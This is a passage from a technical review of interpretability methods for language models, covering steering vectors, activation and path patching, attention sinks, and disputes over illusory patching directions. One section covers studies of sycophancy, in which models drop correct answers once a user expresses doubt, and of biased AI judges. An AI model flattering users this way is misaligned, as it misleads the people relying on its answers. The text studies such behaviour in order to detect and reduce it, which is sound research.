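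Xu and colleagues test whether each direction only represents "low score" by swapping directions between cues. If so, the bandwagon direction should work as well on the authority task as the authority direction does. Swapped directions had 39–45% of the original effect, so the directions probably contain something specific to each cue. But they also moved scores 2.8 to 4.5 times as far as random directions did, which is what a shared low-score component would produce. Xu and colleagues conclude that the control rules out a shared score axis, but it rules out only that such an axis explains the whole effect. The comparison also favours the original directions somewhat, because the strength was optimal for them and not for their replacements.

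A more direct test would be to build a direction from clean answers that scored low because they were poor, and then steer with it. If steering with this direction reproduced most of the effect, the "bias" directions would largely represent scores.

The researchers then used projections onto the directions to predict which answers would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks excluded from training, a logistic regression on these projections reached an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.82, while GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the text, reached about 0.63. The comparison is uneven because the regression was trained on labelled examples and GPT-4o-mini was given none. The same types of cue also appeared in all the benchmarks, and their effects differed greatly. Bandwagon cues lowered Llama's scores by 1.56 points, but negative sentiment lowered them by only 0.07. A predictor that only recognised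 the type of cue might therefore do well, and accurate prediction is in any case not evidence that the judge uses the directions.

Xu and colleagues formally claim only that manipulating the direction is enough to change biased scoring. They leave open whether the judge normally uses the direction when it produces biased scores. This reading fits the evidence, although part of the direction may control scores in general.

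### From steering to use

Many papers go further and conclude that a model uses a direction because steering along it changes behaviour. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Adding v to the activations produces the behaviour.
2. The effect is due to v itself and not to the size of the push or to general damage.
3. Later layers process the steered activation in the same way as activations that come from ordinary text.
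4. In ordinary text, the projection onto v is higher when the behaviour occurs, by an amount comparable to the push.
5. Therefore, in ordinary text, a higher projection onto v causes the behaviour.

Steering experiments with good controls support the first two premises. Probes support part of the fourth, but studies often don't compare the amounts. Xu and colleagues used steering strengths from 2.19 to 75.75, which are hard to interpret without knowing how large a shift a real cue produces at the same layer.

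The third premise is usually assumed, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily it can fail in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. In real networks, they found that three common methods, including patching along a difference of means, moved activations away from their natural distribution. They call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't. A pernicious divergence may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output, but it matters to someone tracing a bias, because the pathway that changes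 the output may not be the one the model normally uses.

Even if all the premises hold, different vectors can have the same steering effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a direction $v_0$ has no effect on later layers, v and v + $v_0$ have identical effects on the output, to a linear approximation. But if $v_0$ is perpendicular to v, a head that writes only along $v_0$ scores zero on v and above zero on v + $v_0$. A researcher therefore can't determine from a successful steering experiment which of the two to use for measuring heads.

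### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues turned this freedom into a specific objection to subspace patching, which sets an activation's projection to the value it has on another prompt. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along v, the researcher computes

$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A \cdot v - h_B \cdot v)\,v$$

Their toy network copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

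Patching from input 5 into input 1 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the third unit, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been changed to 5. This happens because the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first unit activates the second unit, which is always inactive in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another by naming the recipient. For example, if Mary and John had gone to a shop and John was handing over some milk, the correct answer was Mary. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. In the hidden activations of one MLP, patching along the resulting direction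 reduced the logit gap between the two names by 46.7%, but patching the entire activation widened the gap by 8%. The MLP's second matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

By contrast, a direction from the residual stream reversed the gap (a reduction of 140.7%) and flipped 74.8% of answers. Removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads ignore only lowered the reduction to 127.5%. Makelov and his co-authors therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all information at a position must pass, and checking more than the final output.

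In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect how networks spread information over many units. They argue that the test for illusions would also flag the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees the network uses. The output weights ignore part of that unit's direction, and removing that part makes the patch give 1.8 instead of 5, achieving only 20% of the intended change.

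This calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is 0.45. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and after rescaling, the patch gives the full 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives the full 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the toy network's single output. The toy network therefore doesn't discredit the test or show that the test can detect an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction look like the genuine one.

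The argument about real models carries more weight. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also object to a second experiment, on factual knowledge, that trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only force one particular answer. These are fair criticisms of how much the examples prove. However, Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP direction on new names and sentence patterns, and they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so that direction is hard to see as a discovery about how the model computes. The two sides largely agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also found a direction that changed about 70% of answers as intended.

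In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off and see which interventions had depended on them. When DAS was trained on a model whose planted pathways were easy to detect, 81–100% of its successes on a task about "he" and "she" depended mainly on those pathways. Distance from natural activations did not expose these false successes, which tended to lie closer to natural activations on this task than the genuine ones did.

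Liu and Chen also tested the unmodified models by restricting later neurons to their normal ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on abnormal activity. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but only when the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

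Dormant pathways are therefore a risk, especially for methods that optimise a direction for its effect on the output. The risk is lower for a difference of means in the residual stream, because it is calculated without using that effect. Searching over layers and strengths for the largest effect brings some of the risk back.

### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

A direction can also have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual prompts. If steering adds 2 to a logit difference on 70% of prompts and subtracts 1 on the other 30%, the average change is an increase of 1.1, but "the model uses this direction" is a poor description of the 30% where the difference fell.

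Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were among the first to document this variation. For some concepts, irrelevant biases accounted for much of the difference in a vector's effect from one input to another, and some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. How well a concept could be steered depended mostly on the dataset and less on the model.

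Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors trained on seven types of prompt. All seven types produced the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely across samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. The vectors often pointed in different directions, yet no prompt type clearly outperformed the rest. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants and found that behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

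The geometry of the activations partly explains how well steering works. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated. If the differences point in many directions, their average describes few of them, and there may be no single direction for the model to use. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation predict steering success across several model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

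These findings also affect how to read the results on AI judges. Keeping only pairs whose scores changed a lot probably makes the two groups easier to separate, so these pairs may be easier to steer than biased answers in general. A Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions and does not measure how many individual scores moved the wrong way. Reporting the share of inputs with a reversed effect, including inputs where the cue originally made little difference, would show how widely the direction applies.

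## What an attention head reads and writes

Steering can show that a direction affects the answer, but not how the signal reached the position where the model answers. To trace the opinion in the helium question from the user's letter "B" to the last token, we have to work out which positions each head reads from and what it adds to the residual stream.

### Queries, keys, values and the output matrix

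A head working at position i multiplies the state there by a query matrix, which gives a query $q_i$. It multiplies the state $x_j$ at every position j up to and including i by a key matrix, which gives a key $k_j$. The dot product of query and key determines how much the head reads from each position:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d}}}$$

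Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, which is 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. Together they form the attention pattern.

A third matrix, $W_V$, turns each $x_j$ into a value, a short vector that holds whatever the head will copy from that position. The head averages the values using the attention weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands the result to the full width of the residual stream. Because these steps are linear, the head output at position i is

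$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used this form to split a head into two independent parts. The queries and keys determine where the head reads, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from there. Two heads can therefore have identical attention patterns but write different things.

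Elhage and colleagues left out normalisation and constant terms. In a full model, $x_j$ is the normalised copy of the residual stream. A constant added to every value contributes the same vector whatever the attention pattern, because the attention weights add up to one. Some models also share keys and values between heads. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so the four heads that share a set differ only in their queries and output matrices.

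### The contribution along a direction

Taking the dot product of the head output with a direction v gives the central formula for tracing:

$$a_i \cdot v = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\big(W_{OV}\, x_j\big) \cdot v$$

The factor $(W_{OV} x_j) \cdot v$, called the value write, is the amount the head would write along v if it gave position j all its attention. Each position contributes its attention weight times its value write, and these contributions add up exactly to the head's projection onto v.

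Suppose v represents "the user prefers (B)" and a head at the last token reads from three positions:

| Position read | Attention weight | Value write along v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| The user's letter "B" | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| The word "hydrogen" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The head writes 0.65 along v, and 92% of that comes from the letter "B". The first token receives 70% of the attention but contributes nothing along v, so a plot of the attention weights would highlight the wrong token.

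The attention on the first token still has an effect, because it leaves less for the other two. If the head put no attention on that token and divided it all between the others in the same ratio, it would write 2.17 along v, more than three times as much. Attention to an empty position therefore scales down what the head writes from the other positions.

Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show which way a head pushes the model. If the value write at "B" were −3, the head would read the user's opinion just as much but push the model away from it. A value write of zero applies only to v, so the first token might still supply most of what the same head writes along another direction.

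A head can also read one direction and write another. The value write equals $x_j \cdot (W_{OV}^{\top} v)$, so it depends on the projection of $x_j$ onto $W_{OV}^{\top} v$, which may point in a very different direction from $v$. The user's opinion can therefore lie along different directions at the letter "B" and at the last token, even if one head copies it directly from the first to the second.

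A position contributes at most its attention weight times the length of $W_{OV} x_j$ to a head's output, so a position with zero weight contributes nothing. But a head that attends little to "B" can still read the user's opinion from another position if an earlier head has copied it there, for example to the full stop after the user's sentence. An attention map labels each position with its original word, but the state there may also hold information from everything before it.

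### Attention sinks

Real attention patterns often resemble the example. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured attention in 300 passages of 40 tokens each. In most of GPT-2's deeper layers, tokens in the second half of a passage gave 56% of their attention to the first position on average. Erasing the first word's embedding left this figure unchanged, but replacing the first position's encoding (the vector that marks a token's place in the text) with the second position's reduced it to 2%. The attention therefore depended on the position rather than the word there. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

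A head's attention weights must add up to one even when the text contains nothing relevant to the head, and a sink gives it somewhere to put that weight. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that if a head puts all its attention on one position, it can add nothing to the stream only if the value there is zero. Trained models seem to have learned this solution. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), setting the first token's value to zero in heads that gave it more than 75% of their attention left performance about the same or slightly better.

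Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had found a similar pattern in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads give a lot of attention to a separator token between passages, but the more attention a head gave this token, the shorter the vector it copied from the token tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the whole weighted vector, $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, instead of the weight alone. This accounts for tokens that receive attention but have little copied from them. It doesn't measure what the vector represents or whether it adds to or counteracts the rest of the output.

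In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) also take the vector's direction into account. Their measure multiplies the attention weight by the vector's relative length and by its cosine with the attention layer's output. Apart from scaling, this is the central formula with the layer's own output in place of v. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they ranked tokens by several measures, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Their measure was the most reliable guide to which tokens mattered, and raw attention was the least.

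They also dispute that sinks are passive. In their analysis, the first token's vectors tend to point against those from other tokens and cancel weak signals. Both findings could be true, because the first token's value may be dispensable in heads with very strong sinks but still matter in others. When tracing a bias, calculating the sink's value write is safer than assuming it is zero.

### Whether attention explains an answer

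In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer. One network correctly judged a film review negative while attending mostly to the word "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" instead left the prediction practically unchanged. Across film reviews, attention also agreed only weakly with how sensitive the prediction was to each word (a rank correlation of about 0.37).

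Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, detached from the network that normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention patterns differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then used the original and alternative weights to guide a simpler classifier that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.91 with the original weights and 0.70 with the alternative ones, although on one set of medical records it did equally well with either. They concluded that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

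The central formula explains part of the disagreement. If every position has the same value write c, the total is c for any set of weights. A recurrent network mixes each word's state with those of its neighbours, so many positions in a negative review may encode that the review is negative. Shuffling the weights would then change little. Consistent with this, Jain and Wallace also found that the correlation rose to about 0.65 in a model that encodes each word separately. Attention weights can therefore accurately describe where a head read without showing whether reading elsewhere would have changed the result.

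Later experiments on language models point the same way. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, and confirmed a 16–24% increase in attention to these tokens at a distance of five tokens. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and the results in two other models were mixed or slightly worse. However, the intervention affected all heads equally, so it could have helped some and disrupted others. They also confirmed the increase only at short range, while their behavioural tests covered longer distances.

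Even a consistent attention result may not show what causes a model's errors. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) measured attention to false claims in questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" All ten models attended more to the claim on questions they answered wrongly, and in nine of them the difference remained significant after adjusting for the claim's length. Heads that copy the claim's falsity into the answer could produce this result, but so could heads that read the claim more on difficult questions without causing the error.

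### ATLAS: locating bias by attention alone

In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025) used attention weights to find and reduce social bias. Their method, ATLAS, applies to questions that have two people as possible answers and give no basis for choosing between them. In one prompt, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone.

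They define the bias ratio b as the probability of the likelier candidate divided by that of the other. The score for a set of N prompts is

$$\text{EBS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,1-b_i}$$

A model that always finds both candidates equally likely scores 1. If one candidate is always twice as likely, the score is 0.37.

For each prompt, ATLAS measures how much the last token attends to the first token of the likelier candidate, averaged over all heads in each layer. It selects the three layers with the highest averages and, in each, multiplies the attention weights on that candidate's tokens by a factor between 0.01 and 1, chosen to bring the bias ratio as close to 1 as possible. Adiga and colleagues also tried selecting layers by the difference in attention between the two candidates, a more intuitive measure of favouritism, but this reduced bias less.

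The tests used more than 11,000 prompts from three datasets: BBQ, which covers eleven categories such as age and religion, and reworded versions of CrowS-Pairs and WinoGender. Scores rose in every category and for every model.

| Model | Age questions, before | Age questions, after | Average gain, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.309 | 0.746 | 0.313 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.240 | 0.475 | 0.190 |
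| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.486 | 0.579 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.399 | 0.514 | 0.127 |

The four average gains have a mean of 0.20, lower than the 0.28 in the paper's abstract. Fluency hardly changed. On GPT-J, telling the model to act as a fair judge raised the score by at most 0.044 in any category.

ATLAS clearly changes the probabilities, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. The method chooses a scaling factor for each prompt using the bias ratio, which is also the basis of the final score. The search can always choose a factor of 1, which leaves the prompt unchanged, so the score is unlikely to get worse. GPT-J also switched to the other candidate on 26–83% of prompts, depending on the category, which means the intervention overcorrected on those prompts.

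The evidence that bias is located in particular layers is weaker still. Adiga and colleagues found that scaling down attention weights in their three top-ranked layers reduced the bias ratio more than doing the same in random, middle-ranked or bottom-ranked layers. But the top-ranked layers have the most attention to the candidate, so multiplying their weights by the same factor removes more of it. Cutting a weight of 0.3 to a tenth removes 0.27, while cutting a weight of 0.01 removes only 0.009. The comparison shows that these layers carry information about the candidate to the last token, which they would probably do just as much in a question with a clear and fair answer.

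ATLAS never uses the values or the output matrix, so it cannot distinguish a head that copies a stereotype about grandfathers from one that copies only the word. Its intervention, reducing $A_{ij}$, affects both because it shrinks everything the head takes from the attended position. Averaging over heads also hides heads with opposite effects. ATLAS also uses only the first token. If the tokenizer splits "grandfather" into "grand" and "father", the state at "grand" is computed before the model processes "father", so it cannot distinguish a grandfather from a grandson.

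### Probing heads for sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) started from directions instead. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, then challenged each answer with replies like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They defined the sycophancy rate as the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect after the challenge.

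They trained logistic probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it held firm. In Gemma, accuracy peaked at 99.6% in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLPs. Probes on individual attention heads were highly accurate only for a small group of heads in the middle layers. But the two kinds of dialogue also differ in wording. A typical sycophantic reply includes an apology and the sentence "You are absolutely correct to question me!", so a probe that reads activations from the reply could do well by detecting the apology.

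Genadi and colleagues then steered each type of component away from sycophancy using the probe's direction. The table gives the resulting sycophancy rates.

| Intervention | Gemma-3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random directions in MLPs | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe directions in heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
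| Probe directions in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe directions in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The MLP probes decoded the signal easily, but steering with their directions worked no better than steering with random ones in Llama, and slightly worse in Gemma. The estimator may be part of the reason, since difference-of-means directions might have steered the MLPs better than the logistic directions did.

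Steering the heads greatly reduced sycophancy in Llama, although random directions in heads accounted for about a third of the reduction. The result for Gemma is much less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, in which case Gemma would have gone from 35 sycophantic answers out of 86 to 31 out of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On two other benchmarks, steering lowered the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points, and on one of them a truthful system prompt worked about as well for Llama.

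The results also don't show that heads are a better place to intervene than the residual stream. In Llama, adding a constant vector to a head's output is the same as adding a constant vector to the residual stream after that layer's attention step, so steering the residual stream with the right vectors would achieve anything that steering the heads does. The advantage of steering heads may come from the head probes finding better vectors, or from adding vectors at several layers at once.

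To explain why the heads matter, Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. During the second reply, the heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, while the others spread their attention more evenly over the dialogue. This is roughly what one would expect from selecting heads by probe accuracy, because the later part of a dialogue shows whether it is sycophantic, and a probe can find more information in a head that attends to that part.

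Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the user's disagreement. But their intervention adds a vector to a head's output after the head has computed its attention weights, so it can't change attention in that head, only further downstream. They fairly describe the attention patterns as correlational evidence. The patterns show that influential heads read the user's doubt, and the steering result shows that changing those heads' outputs changes the answer. Neither experiment measures how much of the sycophancy signal the heads copy from the doubt.

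### What directions and heads each leave out

In the helium example, a direction alone can show that the signal for "the user prefers (B)" at the last token rises sharply in, say, layer 15, but not where the signal came from. A head may have moved it from the user's letter or from a later token that already contained it, or an MLP may have computed it at the last token. Attention alone can show that a head in layer 15 reads the user's letter, but that head might be copying the letter itself, the fact that a user wrote it, or something about grammar.

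Projecting $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ onto the direction measures how much of a particular signal a head takes from a particular position. The direction may partly record the chosen answer instead of the user's opinion, which would make the score less specific. Studies that score heads for stereotypes face a similar problem. A high score also doesn't show that later layers use what the head wrote, which is why Chen and colleagues searched for sycophancy heads by patching. Because the attention weight and the value are separate factors in the formula, a researcher can make such tests more specific by changing one and keeping the other fixed, either changing the attention weight on the user's letter or replacing the value with one from a prompt without the opinion.

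## Tracing a direction through heads and layers

A head's projection onto a direction describes one step on the route from the user's letter to the model's answer. Other heads, MLPs and intermediate tokens may lie on the same route. To follow it from end to end, researchers combine directions with patching, roughly in this order:

1. Choose a contrast. For the helium question, the researcher could write one prompt in which the user favours (B) and another in which the user favours (D). The two differ in a single token, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
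2. Fit a direction for the contrast at each layer, and check on held-out questions that it separates the two versions.
3. Plot the projection onto each layer's direction at every position. A sharp rise from one layer to the next suggests that the signal arrives there.
4. Split each rise into the contributions of that layer's heads and MLP.
5. Patch the heads with the largest contributions to see which ones change the signal or the answer.
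6. Patch the connections into those heads to find out where they got the signal, then repeat the search from the earlier heads.
7. Intervene on the whole set of heads while the model answers new questions, and compare the effect with that of matched random heads.

Recording activations is enough for the first four steps, while the other three require interventions.

### Scoring a patch

Patching a head takes three runs of the model. The clean run uses one prompt of the pair and the corrupted run uses the other. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but takes one activation from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure the result with a normalised recovery score:

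$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

m is usually the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. Suppose m is 3 when the user favours (D), the clean prompt, and −1 when the user favours (B), the corrupted one. If patching one head into the corrupted run raises m from −1 to 0, the score is (0 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.25, so patching the head restores a quarter of the clean behaviour.

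*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A negative score means the patch moved the model further from the clean answer, and a score above 1 means the patch overshot. If the model gets the clean prompt wrong, the denominator can become negative and reverse the meaning of the score, so the Mamba study divides by the denominator's absolute value.

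The measure m can also come from inside the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions the projection onto a probe as one option. A head's score then depends on how much of that projection it restores at a chosen layer, regardless of the next token. This is useful for behaviours such as misalignment, which show in a whole answer rather than in one letter.

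Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most among output measures. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so equal contributions can look very different when measured in probabilities. Logit differences can also mislead, because a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, and a patch that only damages the model will lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the right and wrong answers' logits separately reveals this.

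The result can also depend on which way the researcher copies. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with simple logic gates. If the answer requires two heads together, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one does. If either head is sufficient, restoring one works and breaking only one has no effect. A researcher who patches only one way can therefore miss important heads.

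Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter. Earlier researchers had identified three main heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the correct name to the output in the task with Mary and John. Patching one head at a time and measuring logit differences detected only one of them. In a test of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways. Adding random noise to the subject's embedding made the most important MLP layers stand out two to five times as much as replacing the subject with a similar one did. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal range, and they recommend replacing words instead.

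### Direct and total effects

The contributions in step 4 and the patching effects in step 5 can rank the same heads differently. Suppose head A writes 0.6 along v at the last token and head B, in a later layer, writes 1.0, for a total of 1.6. Without A's output, B writes only 0.2, so removing A lowers the total to 0.2. A's direct effect is 0.6, but its total effect is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4.

B is the more important head by direct effect, but A is more important by total effect, because removing A reduces the signal by 1.4 and removing B reduces it by only 1.0. The direct effects add up to the signal, but the total effects add up to 2.4, because they count the 0.8 that depends on both heads twice. Removing A eliminates 88% of the signal and removing B eliminates 63%, but these percentages are not the heads' shares of the signal, since both include that 0.8.

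Path patching separates the two kinds of effect by changing A's output only in the input of one chosen component. Removing A's output from only B's input lowers the total to 0.8, which consists of A's own 0.6 and the 0.2 that B still writes. Removing only A's direct contribution leaves B's 1.0. The researcher can also change only the input to B's queries, keys or values, which separates A's effect on where B reads from its effect on what B copies. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, estimate these shares from dot products, without interventions. On the task with Mary and John, they found that the heads that output the name depended mostly on their queries.

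Another option is to hold B at its original output while removing A. Whatever effect remains did not pass through B. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) used such tests on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts paired sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for complaints, and the model had to label a new sentence. About 60% of the effect of changing the class passed through the heads that look up the matching label.

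Testing every path takes a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and about half a million pairs of heads in different layers, and each test needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx \left(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where a is a head's output. The derivative describes how m responds to a small change in that output during the corrupted run. A single backward pass computes it for all heads, so the researcher needs two forward passes and one backward pass instead of 1,024 patched runs.

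The estimate would be exact if the model were linear. It fails where an effect has saturated. If a later head already gives one token 99% of its attention, a small change has little effect, so the derivative is near zero, but a large change could redirect the attention completely. Saurez and colleagues also list normalisation as a source of error. Attribution patching is therefore best for shortlisting heads for actual patching.

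### An early trace of sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) were early to combine a direction with path patching. They estimated a sentiment direction from positive and negative adjectives, then studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is".

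They worked backwards from the output. Four heads had a substantial effect on the choice between words like "great" and "terrible". Three attended mainly to the adjective and the verb, and the fourth attended mainly to the second "movie", a neutral word. Path patching into the fourth head and one of the others identified two heads in an earlier layer that read the adjective and the verb and write the sentiment to "movie", where the later heads read it. With a lower threshold, the circuit grew to nine heads.

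To check the role of the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues patched the circuit at the adjective and the verb. Patching the complete activations reduced the logit difference by 75% and flipped 97% of answers. Patching only along the sentiment direction reduced it by 54.8% and flipped 58.3%. The direction therefore carried most of the effect, but tracing it alone would have missed a considerable part.

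Sentiment often passes through a neutral word or punctuation mark in this way. The researchers tested the larger Pythia-2.8B on stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. With the attention patterns held fixed, changing the values at the commas after these statements reduced the logit difference by 37%, almost as much as changing the values at the words before the commas (38%). On film reviews that the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every position lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

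These directions came from DAS, which can exploit dormant pathways, and the random controls don't rule out that it did so here. However, replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average, which doesn't rely on any direction, reduced accuracy by a similar 19 points. The user's opinion in the helium question could take a similar route, so a search limited to heads that read the user's letter might miss much of the signal.

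### What complicates a trace

A concept's direction can change from layer to layer. A head in layer 10 might write the user's opinion along one direction, and an MLP in layer 15 might convert it to another. Projecting the early head's output onto the later direction would then give zero, even though the signal came from that head. One solution is to choose a direction at a single later layer and use patching to measure each earlier head's total effect along it, including effects that pass through such conversions.

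Vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, so researchers often compare cosines across layers instead of raw projections. But the cosine with v can rise even if no component writes along v. A state with a projection of 1 and a length of 10 has a cosine of 0.1. If a head cancels unrelated content and shortens the state to 8, the cosine rises to 0.125 with the same projection. Removing a head that writes a long vector perpendicular to v can similarly shorten the final state. The normalisation before the output then divides by a smaller number, which increases every other component's contribution to the logits.

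Heads whose output has a low cosine with a direction can still matter. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2 reassembles words that the tokenizer has split, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". Three heads near the start of the network wrote vectors with a mean cosine of 0.053 to the embedding of the complete word, so a threshold of 0.1 would have excluded them. Yet patching all three closed 39% of the gap between failed and successful words, measured by how closely a late state matched that of the unsplit word. Patching one head alone closed 17% and patching the other two together closed 7%, so the combined effect was much larger than the sum of 24%.

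A signal can also be spread over many heads. In the study by Gao and Gao, no head directly added more than 0.2 to the log-probability difference between the labels, so a difference of 1.3 needed at least seven heads. About twenty heads wrote each sentence's class into the position of its label. Together they carried 64–92% of the effect, though none carried more than 5%. Removing six heads that the researchers had named as writing the class did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. A test of a few leading heads can therefore fail even if the description of the whole group is correct.

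Some heads work against the signal. Gao and Gao found about two dozen that write against the most recent label, and removing them nearly tripled the model's preference for the correct label. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that such heads make a circuit hard to evaluate, because a set of heads that leaves them out can restore all of the original behaviour while missing half of the heads that support it.

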